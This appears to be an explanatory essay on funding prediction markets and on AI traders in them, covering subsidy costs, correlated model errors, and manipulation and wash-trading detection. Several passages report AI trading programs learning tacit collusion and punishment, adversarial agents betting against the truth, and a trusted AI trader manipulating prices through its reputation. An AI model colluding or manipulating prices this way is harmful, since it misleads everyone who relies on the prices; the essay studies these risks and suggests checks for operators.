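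In the COVID market, even a small subsidy could have given traders a strong incentive to correct a large error. If an epidemiologist had put the chance at 30 percent when the price was 3 percent, an LMSR with b set to $400 would have offered her an expected profit of about $185.

These sums hold only if the agent knows the price is wrong before it pays for research. If only one market in four is wrong by ten points, the agent has to research all four to find it. Covering that research takes a b of about $1,600, which puts the market maker's maximum loss at about $1,100. Rivals raise the cost further, since one of them may correct the price before the agent finishes its research.

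A sponsor should usually expect to lose less than the maximum if the market closes before the answer becomes public. With b at $10,000, correcting a price from 50 to 52 percent costs the sponsor $8 on average. If the market is still open when the result is announced, traders push the price to nearly 0 or 100 percent, and the sponsor loses almost the full $6,930. Whoever reads the announcement fastest collects nearly all of that money. A sponsor that wants a forecast of the inflation rate should therefore close the market the evening before the release.

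In long-running markets, no subsidy of this kind can make small price corrections more profitable than holding bonds. To move the price from 50 to 52 percent with b at $10,000, a trader has to stake $408 for an expected profit of $8, or 2 percent. If the question takes a year to settle and safe bonds pay 4 percent, bonds would earn her more. Increasing b doesn't help, because it raises the stake and the profit by the same proportion. The exchange would have to pay interest on stakes. It would also have to avoid charging trading fees, since she expects to make only about 1 cent per contract, less than Kalshi's usual fee at that price.

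### Who would pay

Works in Progress points out that anyone can read a public price without helping to pay for it. A hospital that wants a good forecast of flu cases may wait for another hospital to sponsor the market. Small improvements may also not be worth buying, according to the article, since people usually act the same way whether the chance is 60 or 63 percent. The table supports this objection, because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. A sponsor should choose b based on the smallest error that would change a decision.

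An exchange could fund some useful markets out of its fees. According to Tupikova, Kalshi collected $18.2 million on that record Saturday, enough to cover the maximum loss on about 2,600 yes/no markets with b set to $10,000. But the exchange would pay for information that mostly benefits people who don't trade there. The fees also come largely from sports and parlay bettors, so the subsidy would shrink if those bettors left. A government or charity would be a more dependable sponsor for questions of public importance.

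### Asking AI forecasters directly

A sponsor who expects AI agents to supply the forecasts could skip the market, ask five AI systems for a probability and take the median. At $8 per answer, this would cost $40. The median limits the effect of one unusual answer. If the five answers are 57, 58, 60, 61 and 90 percent, the median is 60 percent, while the average is about 65 percent.

Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* for asking an AI directly. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Prediction markets cover only a few popular questions, and traders often dispute whether an event met the exact terms of the contract. An AI can answer almost any question immediately. Dan Schwarz, whose company FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, adds in Asterisk that people want explanations and follow-up answers as well as a number. A company can also ask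 about its own sales without showing the answer to its competitors, which removes the free-rider problem.

AI can also answer conditional questions, such as how likely a recession would be if a particular party won an election. A market on this question has to refund everyone if the party loses. But Alexander reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions.

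Causal questions are harder still. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a recession after its victory wouldn't show that the party caused it. A market can't settle a bet on whether it did, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the party had lost. The institute is testing AI forecasts of cause and effect on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

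AI is more convenient when it can answer loosely worded questions, but a forecast can't be scored if nobody can tell whether it came true. To trust such an answer, a buyer still needs the AI's record on precisely worded questions and some evidence that this record applies to their question.

One advantage of a market over asking AI systems directly is that traders lose money when they are wrong. Anyone can also enter a market, so the sponsor doesn't have to decide which systems to trust. If a little-known developer builds a better forecaster, it can profit by correcting the price before the sponsor has heard of the developer. A sponsor who asks AI systems directly can weight them by their past scores, but has to find them first and keep checking them.

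Open entry matters most when the familiar systems make the same mistakes, since five similar models may give the sponsor little more information than one. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, that year. Using the median of their forecasts would have repeated the mistake. A market would at least have rewarded a researcher who knew better for betting against them.

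Markets can also draw out knowledge that people haven't published. Suppose public evidence suggests a 60 percent chance that a factory will open on time, but a local builder has seen that work has stopped and puts the chance at 10 percent. With b at $400, she could expect to make about $220 by correcting the price. Paying for private knowledge can be harmful, though, if the knowledge comes from an employee breaking a promise of confidentiality or from someone who can delay the opening to win a bet. If the facts are already public, a sponsor gets much less from opening the market to everyone.

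Direct AI forecasts may also depend on markets more than they appear to, since the baseline models on ForecastBench did much better when they could see the market price. If cheap AI forecasts draw attention and money away from markets, those systems could lose one of their best sources of information. Newer systems that do more of their own research may depend less on market prices. A buyer can check this by comparing the same system's forecasts with and without access to those prices.

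A sponsor can combine the two methods by opening an LMSR market at the AI systems' median. Suppose public information points to 60 percent and b is $10,000. If the market opens at 50 percent, the sponsor pays traders an average of $201 to move the price to 60 percent, which one $8 forecast could have done. If it opens at 60 percent, a trader who knows only what the AI systems know can't expect to profit, and the subsidy goes to people or agents who know more. The sponsor's maximum loss rises from $6,930 to about $9,160, because opening at 60 percent makes the possible loss larger if the event doesn't happen.

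The sponsor can then compare the Brier scores of the opening and closing prices over many questions. If the closing prices score no better, asking the AI systems directly is cheaper for questions of that kind.

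## Testing whether many AI traders know more than one

Opening a market to everyone is worth paying for only if the traders together predict better than one good AI system would alone. They can do this when they have different information or make different mistakes, because trading combines their information and cancels out some of their mistakes. A thousand accounts running the same model may all have the same information and make the same mistakes.

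### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. If each forecaster's error has a variance of v, the error of their average has a variance of:

v × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

The average of n forecasters with unrelated errors would have a variance of v ÷ n. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would carry as much information as the group:

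N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

For ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.70, that is 10 ÷ (1 + 6.3), or about 1.4.

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.10 | r = 0.40 | r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

However many forecasters join, the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r.

The effective number measures how much the extra forecasters add, so it can be low even when the forecast is good. If an event really has a 60 percent chance and ten perfect forecasters all say 60, they will all miss by the same amount whatever happens. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so the ten count as one, even though no crowd could have done better.

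### Markets made of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in markets where every trader was a copy of the same language model. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer.

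Ten copies traded in random order for three rounds per question, using an LMSR with b set to $100. Each copy started with $100 and carried its balance across 50 questions. It saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the price, it spent a share of its money equal to the gap. A copy with $100 that was 90 percent confident in an answer priced at 60 cents would spend $30.

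The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies didn't help.

| Copies in the market | Correct answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.4 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.5 |

The markets did no better than a single copy, but they were not clearly worse, because the margins of error overlap. If ten agents were each right 70 percent of the time and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time, and with 40 such agents, more than 99 percent.

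Copies of three other small models had correlations between 0.61 and 0.83. When Begin and colleagues paired models from different companies, the correlation fell to 0.40. Mixing models helped more than anything else they tried, but at that correlation, ten agents are still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, worked almost as well and didn't require a second model. It lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. These markets got 73.2 percent of questions right, compared with 70.4 percent without the roles, a difference small enough to be luck. Making the model's answers more random also lowered the correlation, but too much randomness made the answers worse.

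### Why copies of a model agree

Begin and colleagues trace much of the agreement to preference training, which trains a model to favor the kinds of answers that people or other models rated more highly. They compared models before and after this step. In the Tulu 3 family, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the version before preference training was barely better than guessing, which may have kept its correlation low.

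Their explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's answers on the most preferred one, so copies that used to vary in their answers now give the same one. Although additional copies became less useful after the training, each copy became more useful on its own. The larger Tulu model answered 67.9 percent of questions correctly before the training and 78.1 percent after.

The experiment probably overstates the problem in real markets. Models that learned from similar text are likely to get questions about misconceptions wrong, and the agents did no research. They also followed a fixed betting rule and claimed to be 90 to 100 percent confident whether or not they were usually right. Agents that read different sources and learn from the price might disagree more.

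None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, but better models won't necessarily disagree more. Begin and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and others of over 350 language models, which found that correlated errors were widespread and that more capable models had more of them.

Agreement does no harm if the agents are right. In a simulation described in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's value more closely as language models replaced random traders, and agreement among the models sped this up when their shared information was accurate. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that a market design that copes with random traders, whose mistakes tend to cancel out, may not cope with traders who share their errors. Competition between identically informed traders, as in the Kyle example, would only push the price closer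 to the shared mistake.

### When some agents bet against the truth

Begin and colleagues also replaced some of the honest agents with adversaries, which were told to work out the right answer and bet against it. With five adversaries among the ten agents, the market's accuracy fell to 59.2 percent, and with nine it was 59.6 percent. When the agents debated instead of trading, nine adversaries reduced accuracy to 44.0 percent. But with one adversary, debate was more accurate than the market, at 74.0 percent compared with 67.6 percent.

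In another test, the adversaries skipped a bet whenever the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. With nine adversaries, accuracy rose from 58.4 to 75.2 percent. Begin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the adversaries deter themselves, because betting against a market that strongly favors one answer is expensive.

That result is weak evidence about real adversaries, because the rule as described depends on the right answer, which a real trader wouldn't know. The rule also kept adversaries out when the market was confidently right and let them trade when the market was wrong. An adversary running the same model as the honest agents tends to share their mistakes, so when it bets against its own beliefs, it may push the price toward the right answer.

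### Whether prices combine private information

Agents with different owners may know different things even if they run the same model. For the price to reflect everything they know, each agent has to infer what the others know from the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* describes an experiment that tested whether three agents could do this in a market run by an LMSR. The agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a certain level, which depended on whether its sales had passed 1 million in countries A, B and C. Sales in each country had an independent 50 percent chance of having passed that mark.

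In the version labeled "hard", the answer was Yes only if sales had passed 1 million in all three countries, which they had. Each agent knew the result for one country.

| Agent | What it knows | What it can infer from the price | Correct price of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country A passed | Nothing yet | 25 cents |
| 2 | Country B passed | A passed, or the price would be 0 | 50 cents |
| 3 | Country C passed | A and B both passed | $1 |

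If agent 3 ignored the price, it would value Yes at 25 cents and sell at 50, moving the price the wrong way.

The hardest version is based on a well-known logic puzzle. The answer was Yes only if exactly two of three countries had passed. All three had, so the right answer was No. Each agent knew the results for only two countries. Agent 1 knew that B and C had passed, so the answer depended on A, and it should have set the price at 50 cents. Agent 2 knew that A and C had passed and should have left the price there.

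Agent 3 knew that A and B had passed, and it could work out C's result because the price hadn't moved. If C had failed, agent 2 would have known. It would also have known that B had passed, because agent 1 would have set the price at zero if both B and C had failed. Agent 2 would then have been certain that exactly two countries had passed and would have raised the price to $1. It didn't, so C must have passed too, and agent 3 should cut the price to zero.

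The main experiment ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In April, another 576 markets used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. The last two columns show how often the final price came within 10 cents of the right answer.

| Difficulty | Median price of the right answer, January | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
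|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About $1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | About $1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 73 cents | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 50 cents | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The medians make the January markets look better than they were, because a minority of the markets ended with nearly all the probability on the wrong answer. Trading barely improved the average Brier score, from 0.274 for the opening prices, which contained no information, to 0.266 for the final prices. In April, the final prices scored 0.149.

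In the hardest version, the April models mostly avoided large errors without finding the answer. Only 10.4 percent of their markets ended confidently wrong, down from 30.3 percent across all the January teams, but 66.0 percent ended near 50 cents. Someone reading a price of 50 cents can't tell whether the event is a coin toss or whether the traders together know the answer but have failed to combine their information.

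People also have trouble with this kind of puzzle. In earlier laboratory experiments, most managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others knew. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested AI agents in a different setting, double auctions in which traders post offers to buy and sell, and found that prices settled at the competitive level less reliably than in markets with human traders.

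Letting the agents post public comments didn't help, although three honest comments would have revealed the answer in every version. Running the markets for longer didn't help either. Newer models have since replaced those used in April and may reason better about other traders, so an operator should repeat the test with the models that now trade in its market.

The experiment also shows why owners would keep upgrading their agents. In the January markets, an agent made £14.08 more profit for each point it scored on an index of general capability, but £11.02 less for each point in its team's average. By these estimates, if one of three agents improved by 10 points, it would make about £104 more and the others about £37 less each. If all three improved by 10 points, each would make only about £31 more.

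### AI traders that learn not to compete

This rivalry improves prices because each agent tries to profit before the others do. Agents that trade against each other repeatedly might instead learn to trade less. In the Kyle example, a contract costs 50 cents, the AI traders think it is worth 64, and every 1,000 contracts they buy raises the price by a cent. The table shows what two of them would earn, assuming orders move the price by the same amount in each case.

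| What the two traders do | Contracts bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4,667 each | 59.3 cents | $218 each |
| Both hold back | 3,500 each | 57 cents | $245 each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3,500 and 5,250 | 58.75 cents | $184 and $276 |

A trader that stops holding back gains $31 on that contract. If its rival responds by competing on the next two contracts, the trader loses $27 on each, so it would have done better to keep holding back. While both hold back, the price moves only halfway to their estimate, as it would with only one trader.

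*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple learning programs can reach this result without communicating. In each period of the simulation, two traders knew the value of a new asset. Each trader kept a table estimating how profitable an order of each size would be in each situation. It usually chose the order with the highest estimate, occasionally tried one at random, and updated the table with the result. The situation included the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value, but not the other trader's orders.

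When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish each other. They traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved by a normal amount. If it had moved too far, a sign that someone had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two periods and earned less. Their profits were normally about 10 percent above the competitive level. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

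This punishment also required many investors who ignored new information and bought when the price looked low to them and sold when it looked high. In simulations with few of these investors or a lot of random trading, the programs still made extra profits, but through the same kind of learning flaw that can make market makers' algorithms overcharge. When random traders happen to push the price the same way as a large order, the order loses a lot of money, so the program lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops trying them. If random trading instead makes a large order unusually profitable, the program keeps using it until the estimate comes back down. Both programs therefore become too cautious, which happens to benefit them both. When Dou and colleagues forced one to trade aggressively, the other didn't react.

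In both cases, prices became less informative and trades moved them more. Someone who saw several well-informed traders in the market might expect the price to be more accurate than it was.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because the traders have no agreement or intent. That distinction may matter a great deal to a court, but it doesn't change how inaccurate the price is.

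A more practical objection is that the simulated programs needed 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, and no prediction market lists that many contracts. A developer could, however, train traders in simulation first. The simulated traders also all ran the same algorithm with the same settings. In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues suggested that this could happen in practice if many firms build their traders on similar foundation models.

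Newer learning methods can find punishment strategies much faster. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of neural-network traders for 40,000 rounds. In each round, both traders had to sell 100 units over ten periods, and faster selling pushed the price down for both. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly in the early periods than competing traders would. When the researchers forced one trader to sell more at the start, the other responded by selling faster. In every pair, the first trader lost more from this response than it had gained by selling more at the start. The setting had only two traders, almost no random price movement and no private information, so the result supports the punishment mechanism but is not direct evidence about forecasts.

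Collusion seems to weaken as the number of traders grows. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, adding traders reduced the extra profits from collusion, whether it came from punishment or from flawed learning. A small market with two or three AI traders is therefore more at risk of collusion than a presidential election market with hundreds.

More capable traders might also coordinate in more harmful ways. In slides for a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein (2026) describes follow-up simulations in which traders that could plan ahead learned to create price bubbles together and then sell. Goldstein adds that early theoretical work suggests people may still have an advantage over such algorithms in many cases.

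### Checks for a market operator

Begin and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider requiring traders to disclose their models. An operator could start by recording each automated account's model, version and main data sources. Two accounts running the same model on different sources may be more independent than two running different models on the same news feed.

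The operator should then weight the accounts by how much money they trade. Suppose accounts running the same model have a correlation of 0.70 and those running different models have a correlation of 0.40, as in Begin and colleagues' tests. If each model has many accounts of similar size, the effective number is about:

1 ÷ (0.70 × S + 0.40 × (1 − S))

Here S is the sum of the squares of each model's share of the money.

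| Models' shares of the money | S | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 100% | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| Three models, 80%, 10% and 10% | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Three models, a third each | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Ten models, 10% each | 0.10 | 2.3 |

These correlations come from small models, so an operator needs to measure the correlations in its own market. Trades show which side an account took but not its exact forecast. The operator can instead run the disclosed models on its open questions, without showing them the market price, and compare their errors once the questions resolve. This test doesn't measure what the accounts' owners add, but the operator can run it without the traders' cooperation.

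The operator also needs to compare copies of a model with skilled people, because an unexpected result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. If errors on the same questions have a correlation of 0.85 between two copies and 0.80 between two skilled people, most of the agreement comes from events that were hard to predict. If the correlation between the two people is 0.50, the copies probably share mistakes that people don't.

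An operator could more simply compare the market's Brier score with that of the most widely used model, asked at the same moment. If the model's forecast is 50 percent and the market's is 60, and 60 is correct, the market's expected score is better by only 0.01. The operator would need about 400 unrelated questions with gaps of that size for the average difference to be two standard errors above zero. With gaps of 5 points, it would need about 1,600. If the market shows no advantage after that many questions, people who use its prices as forecasts could get much the same forecast by asking the model.

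An operator can look for collusion by checking whether AI traders' joint profits fall as more of them enter. In the Kyle example, joint profits fell from $400 with four competing traders to $300 with nine. The operator should compare similar markets with similar amounts of recreational betting, since more recreational money would raise profits by itself.

Profits can stay high without collusion as more traders enter, because traders with different information compete less directly. If the new traders bring new information, prices a week before the close should become more accurate. If profits stay high and accuracy doesn't improve, collusion is more likely. Falling profits don't rule out collusion, though, because it also weakens when traders enter.

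*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) likewise warns that high profits alone don't establish collusion and recommends using several criteria, including whether traders retaliate. To check for retaliation, the operator can find times when one AI account traded unusually heavily and see whether the same rivals then traded more aggressively in the next few similar markets, even without news.

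Traders that have merely learned to be too cautious won't retaliate, but the operator can compare the price with the forecasts of the models that the accounts run. If the models' forecast is 64 percent and the price stays at 57 cents for days, the traders are passing up expected profit. Fees, limited capital or doubts about their own forecasts could explain some of the gap. If the gap is much larger than these would justify, the operator should try to attract a trader that uses a different kind of algorithm, because it would have a reason to take the profit that the others leave.

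## Detecting manipulation and making it expensive

Someone may also be deliberately keeping a price away from the AI models' forecasts. A campaign might push up the price of its own candidate so that donors think the candidate is winning. People can also fake trading volume to make a market look busier, influence the outcome of an event they have bet on, or interfere with how the exchange settles the bet. These four kinds of manipulation need different defenses. For example, well-informed traders can correct a manipulated price, but they can't stop a player from missing a shot on purpose.

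Trading on secrets is a separate problem, because it usually makes the price more accurate but can still do harm.

### What it costs to push a price

Pushing a price costs money because the manipulator has to pay more for contracts than they are worth. For example, if an LMSR market with b set to $10,000 correctly prices an event at 30 percent, a manipulator has to buy about 13,500 No contracts for $10,986 to push the price down to 10 percent.

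If the event doesn't happen: gain of $2,513  
If it happens: loss of $10,986  
Expected loss: (0.30 × 10,986) − (0.70 × 2,513) ≈ $1,540

A trader who knows that the correct probability is 30 percent can push the price back up by buying Yes. Her expected profit is the same $1,540, and it comes from the manipulator. If the manipulator pushes the price down every day for a month and someone corrects it every day, the manipulator's expected loss for the month is about $46,000.

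| Push from a correct 30% | b = $400 | b = $10,000 | b = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 25% | $3 | $64 | $640 |
| To 20% | $11 | $282 | $2,820 |
| To 10% | $61 | $1,540 | $15,400 |

The cost of pushing the price rises in proportion to b, but small pushes are disproportionately cheap. With b at $10,000, undoing a five-point push is worth only $64, so a trader whose research costs $60 would have little reason to do it.

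It also takes less cash to make an unlikely event look more likely than to make it look less likely. Raising the market's estimate from a correct 10 percent to 30 percent requires a stake of $2,513. A trader who moves it back to 10 percent has to stake $10,986 for an expected profit of $1,160, or 10.6 percent. If the market takes three years to settle, she would earn more from bonds that pay 4 percent a year.

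All these figures hold only if someone corrects the price or the manipulator keeps its contracts until the event is decided. If nobody else trades, the LMSR will buy the contracts back at the prices it sold them for. A manipulator that wants a misleading price for only a day can then recover everything except its fees.

### Why a known manipulator can improve a price

Manipulators can even make prices more accurate, according to *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009). The paper adds a manipulator who cares about the price as well as trading profit to a version of Kyle's model. Other traders are unsure what price the manipulator wants.

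The part of the manipulation that others expect has no effect on the price. Suppose everyone expects a campaign to buy 5,000 contracts, which would normally raise the price by 5 cents. Market makers subtract 5,000 from the orders they see before they set the price. If the campaign buys 5,000, the price is the same as it would have been without the campaign.

The unpredictable part of a manipulator's orders acts like extra noise trading, which gives informed traders more to win. If the orders double the standard deviation of the noise in the earlier Kyle example, nine AI traders instead of five can cover their research costs, and the variance that the price leaves unexplained falls from a sixth to a tenth. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson therefore welcomes wealthy interests known to want to manipulate a market, provided almost anyone can trade in it.

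The argument assumes that other traders know a manipulator may be present and roughly how strongly it will try to move the price. It also assumes that someone else can find out the true probability and has enough money to trade on it before anyone relies on the price. A superhuman manipulator threatens the argument mainly because it may be the only trader able to find out the true probability.

### Experiments with pushed prices

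Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006. Some traders received a bonus that rose with the median price. They made higher offers, but the other traders changed the prices they were willing to trade at, and the market was as accurate as it was without manipulators.

In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who had to forecast the asset's value from prices alone. Some traders had a stake in those forecasts and tried to mislead the observers, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

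*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports the opposite result when manipulators had plenty of money and cared only about misleading people. Prices stopped conveying useful information, and people who relied on them made worse forecasts. Market makers can't count on a manipulator to give up as its losses grow. A company that would gain $1 million from a misleading price could afford the $46,000 month in the earlier example many times over.

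Real election markets have mostly recovered quickly from attempts to manipulate them. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied suspected attacks on Wall Street's election betting between 1880 and 1944 and on the online exchange TradeSports. They also placed 15 bets of their own on the 2000 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. But historical cases can't show exactly what the price would have been without the attack, and 15 bets are too few to detect a small lasting effect.

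It can also be hard to tell whether an attack took place. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied transaction records from the exchange Intrade for the 2012 presidential election. One trader lost millions of dollars backing Mitt Romney. They may have wanted to make Romney's campaign look healthier than it was, or they may just have been wrong.

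The largest experiment found that the effects of small pushes to prices can last for months. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone in each of 817 markets on the website Manifold. This created a ten-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down.

| Time after the bets | Gap that remained |
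|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Traders had little to gain from correcting these prices. Manifold used its own currency, which users could turn into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where moving the price by five points would cost more than 200 units, or $2. At a price near 50 percent, a trader who undid one of their bets stood to gain about 10 cents. The average market had only 27 traders. A follow-up on markets whose currency was redeemable for dollars had similar results, though, so the lack of real money isn't the full explanation.

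Part of the explanation may be that traders learn from the price. A trader who thinks an event has a 40 percent chance but sees a price of 45 may decide that others know something she doesn't and raise her estimate. Prices recovered faster when the same question was also on Metaculus, which gave traders another forecast to consult. They also recovered faster in markets with more traders and more activity.

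Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with an experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, who placed random bets at racetracks and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within around 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest the results may differ because racetrack bettors agreed more closely on what the odds should be.

An AI trader that checks hundreds of small markets could correct manipulated prices that human traders ignore, as long as each correction earns more than it costs in computing. But an AI trader that relies heavily on the current price, as the baseline models on ForecastBench did, will treat a manipulated price as evidence and leave much of the error in place.

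### When the best forecaster is the manipulator

Suppose the AI trader with the best record in a market pushes a price from 30 percent to 10. The other traders think there is a 90 percent chance that it has found something, in which case 10 is right, and a 10 percent chance that it is manipulating, in which case 30 is still right:

(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 30) = 12 percent

They therefore raise the price by only two points. If the AI then sells its contracts back to the LMSR, it recovers about $10,550 of the $10,986 it paid. The push costs it roughly $430 instead of $1,540 because its reputation kept others from correcting the price fully.

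The AI doesn't need to be the best forecaster if others believe it is. It could earn that belief with honest trades in markets its owner doesn't care about.

An operator could look for accounts that generally make money but lose it in markets where their owners have an interest. This detects large pushes much more easily than small ones. If an account repeatedly pushes correct prices of 30 percent down to 10 percent and holds its contracts, its average profit should be two standard errors below zero after about 65 unrelated pushes. If it pushes them only to 25 percent, that takes about 1,300.

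Rival traders with access to an equally good model offer better protection against manipulation. If the manipulator runs a model that anyone can use, another trader can run it too and see that its forecast is 30 percent. The danger is greatest when one firm has a much better model than everyone else and no outsider can use it.

A manipulator can also mislead the traders who would otherwise correct the price. If most AI traders read the same news feed, one false report could make them all buy, and the manipulator could profit by selling to them. The misled traders would then be paying for the bets against the truth, which Begin and colleagues' adversaries had to pay for themselves.

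### Fake volume

Readers often treat high trading volume as a sign that many people agree with a price, and Polymarket's home page ranks markets by volume. Traders can inflate volume by wash trading, which means buying and selling among accounts they control, or with partners, without really changing anyone's position.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimated that nearly 25 percent of Polymarket's volume between November 2022 and October 2025 looked like wash trading. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by May 2025 and was back to about 20 percent in early October. Sports markets had the highest share, at 45 percent of all volume, compared with 17 percent in election markets and 3 percent in crypto markets.

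Their method starts from the fact that wash traders keep closing their positions. Market makers do too, but they trade with ordinary customers, while wash traders trade mostly with one another. Each wallet starts with a score for how much of its trading is in markets where it closed its position, and a computer then repeats this step until the scores stop changing:

New score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners)

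Two wallets that close all their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. If a market maker starts at 0.9 and its customers start at 0.2, and they trade only with each other, its score settles at about 0.67 and theirs at about 0.43, so the market maker is easy to tell apart from the wash traders.

Nobody has a list of proven wash trades to check these estimates against, and other definitions give much lower figures. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same scoring method to markets on whether an event will happen by each of several deadlines. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) flagged wallets that did most of their trading with very few partners. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only accounts that traded with themselves or quickly reversed a trade with the same partner, and described its result as a lower bound.

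| Study | Share flagged as possible wash trading |
|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Nearly 25% of volume |
| *Whether Is Not When* | 13.8% of contracts traded |
| *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* | 3.9% of the money buyers paid, but 17.7% of wallets |
| *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* | 0.97% in the median market, 22.2% in the highest |

A capable AI could easily avoid the simplest of these tests by using many accounts with no obvious pattern. The scoring method would be harder to avoid, because lowering an account's score means trading more with outsiders. Sirolly and colleagues found that clusters of wash traders usually lost money when outsiders intercepted their orders.

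Polymarket's users had reason to fake volume because the exchange didn't verify their identities or charge fees, and many of them expected it to give away a new cryptocurrency to active traders. The fees it has since introduced should discourage this. At current rates, one fake trade of a million election contracts at 50 cents costs $12,500 before refunds. But geopolitical contracts still have no fee, and the refunds grow with a customer's volume, which gives customers a new reason to inflate it.

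Fake volume mostly misleads readers about how many people's bets support a price, and it misleads researchers who use volume to predict accuracy. The price itself may still be accurate. The number of contracts on offer near the current price is a better measure of support, because a trader can test whether those offers are real by accepting them.

### Changing the outcome

Traders can sometimes make their own bets come true. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reading a list of words that people had bet he would or wouldn't say. He treated it as a joke, but anyone who knew his plan could have made money from it.

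A deep subsidy makes this problem worse. It makes pushing the price expensive, but it also pays more to anyone who can change the outcome. With b at $10,000, someone who can guarantee an event priced at 5 percent can make almost $30,000 by buying Yes until the price is close to 100 percent. With b at $400, they could make only about $1,200.

Limiting how many contracts each person can hold reduces the temptation. With a limit of 5,000 contracts, the possible profit in the $10,000 market falls from almost $30,000 to about $4,700. The limit should be low enough that the profit wouldn't tempt the people who control the event, and those people shouldn't be allowed to trade at all.

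Exchanges can also list contracts on events that nobody controls. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* explains that American exchanges must monitor trading in real time and may list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. In June 2026 their regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed replacing its bans on five kinds of contract with a case-by-case review. According to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026), the proposal favors contracts on aggregate sports results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions.

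An AI trader gains no special power over events by forecasting better, but it does gain some if it can send messages, spend money or hire people. A market operator should treat an AI agent with these abilities as it would a person who might influence the outcome.

### Disputed settlements

Even if nobody tampers with the event, someone has to decide whether it happened. On Polymarket, holders of a separate cryptocurrency called UMA have voted on disputed cases, with votes weighted by holdings. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States settled as Yes although no deal had been signed. One large holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result wasn't what its users had expected but gave no refunds.

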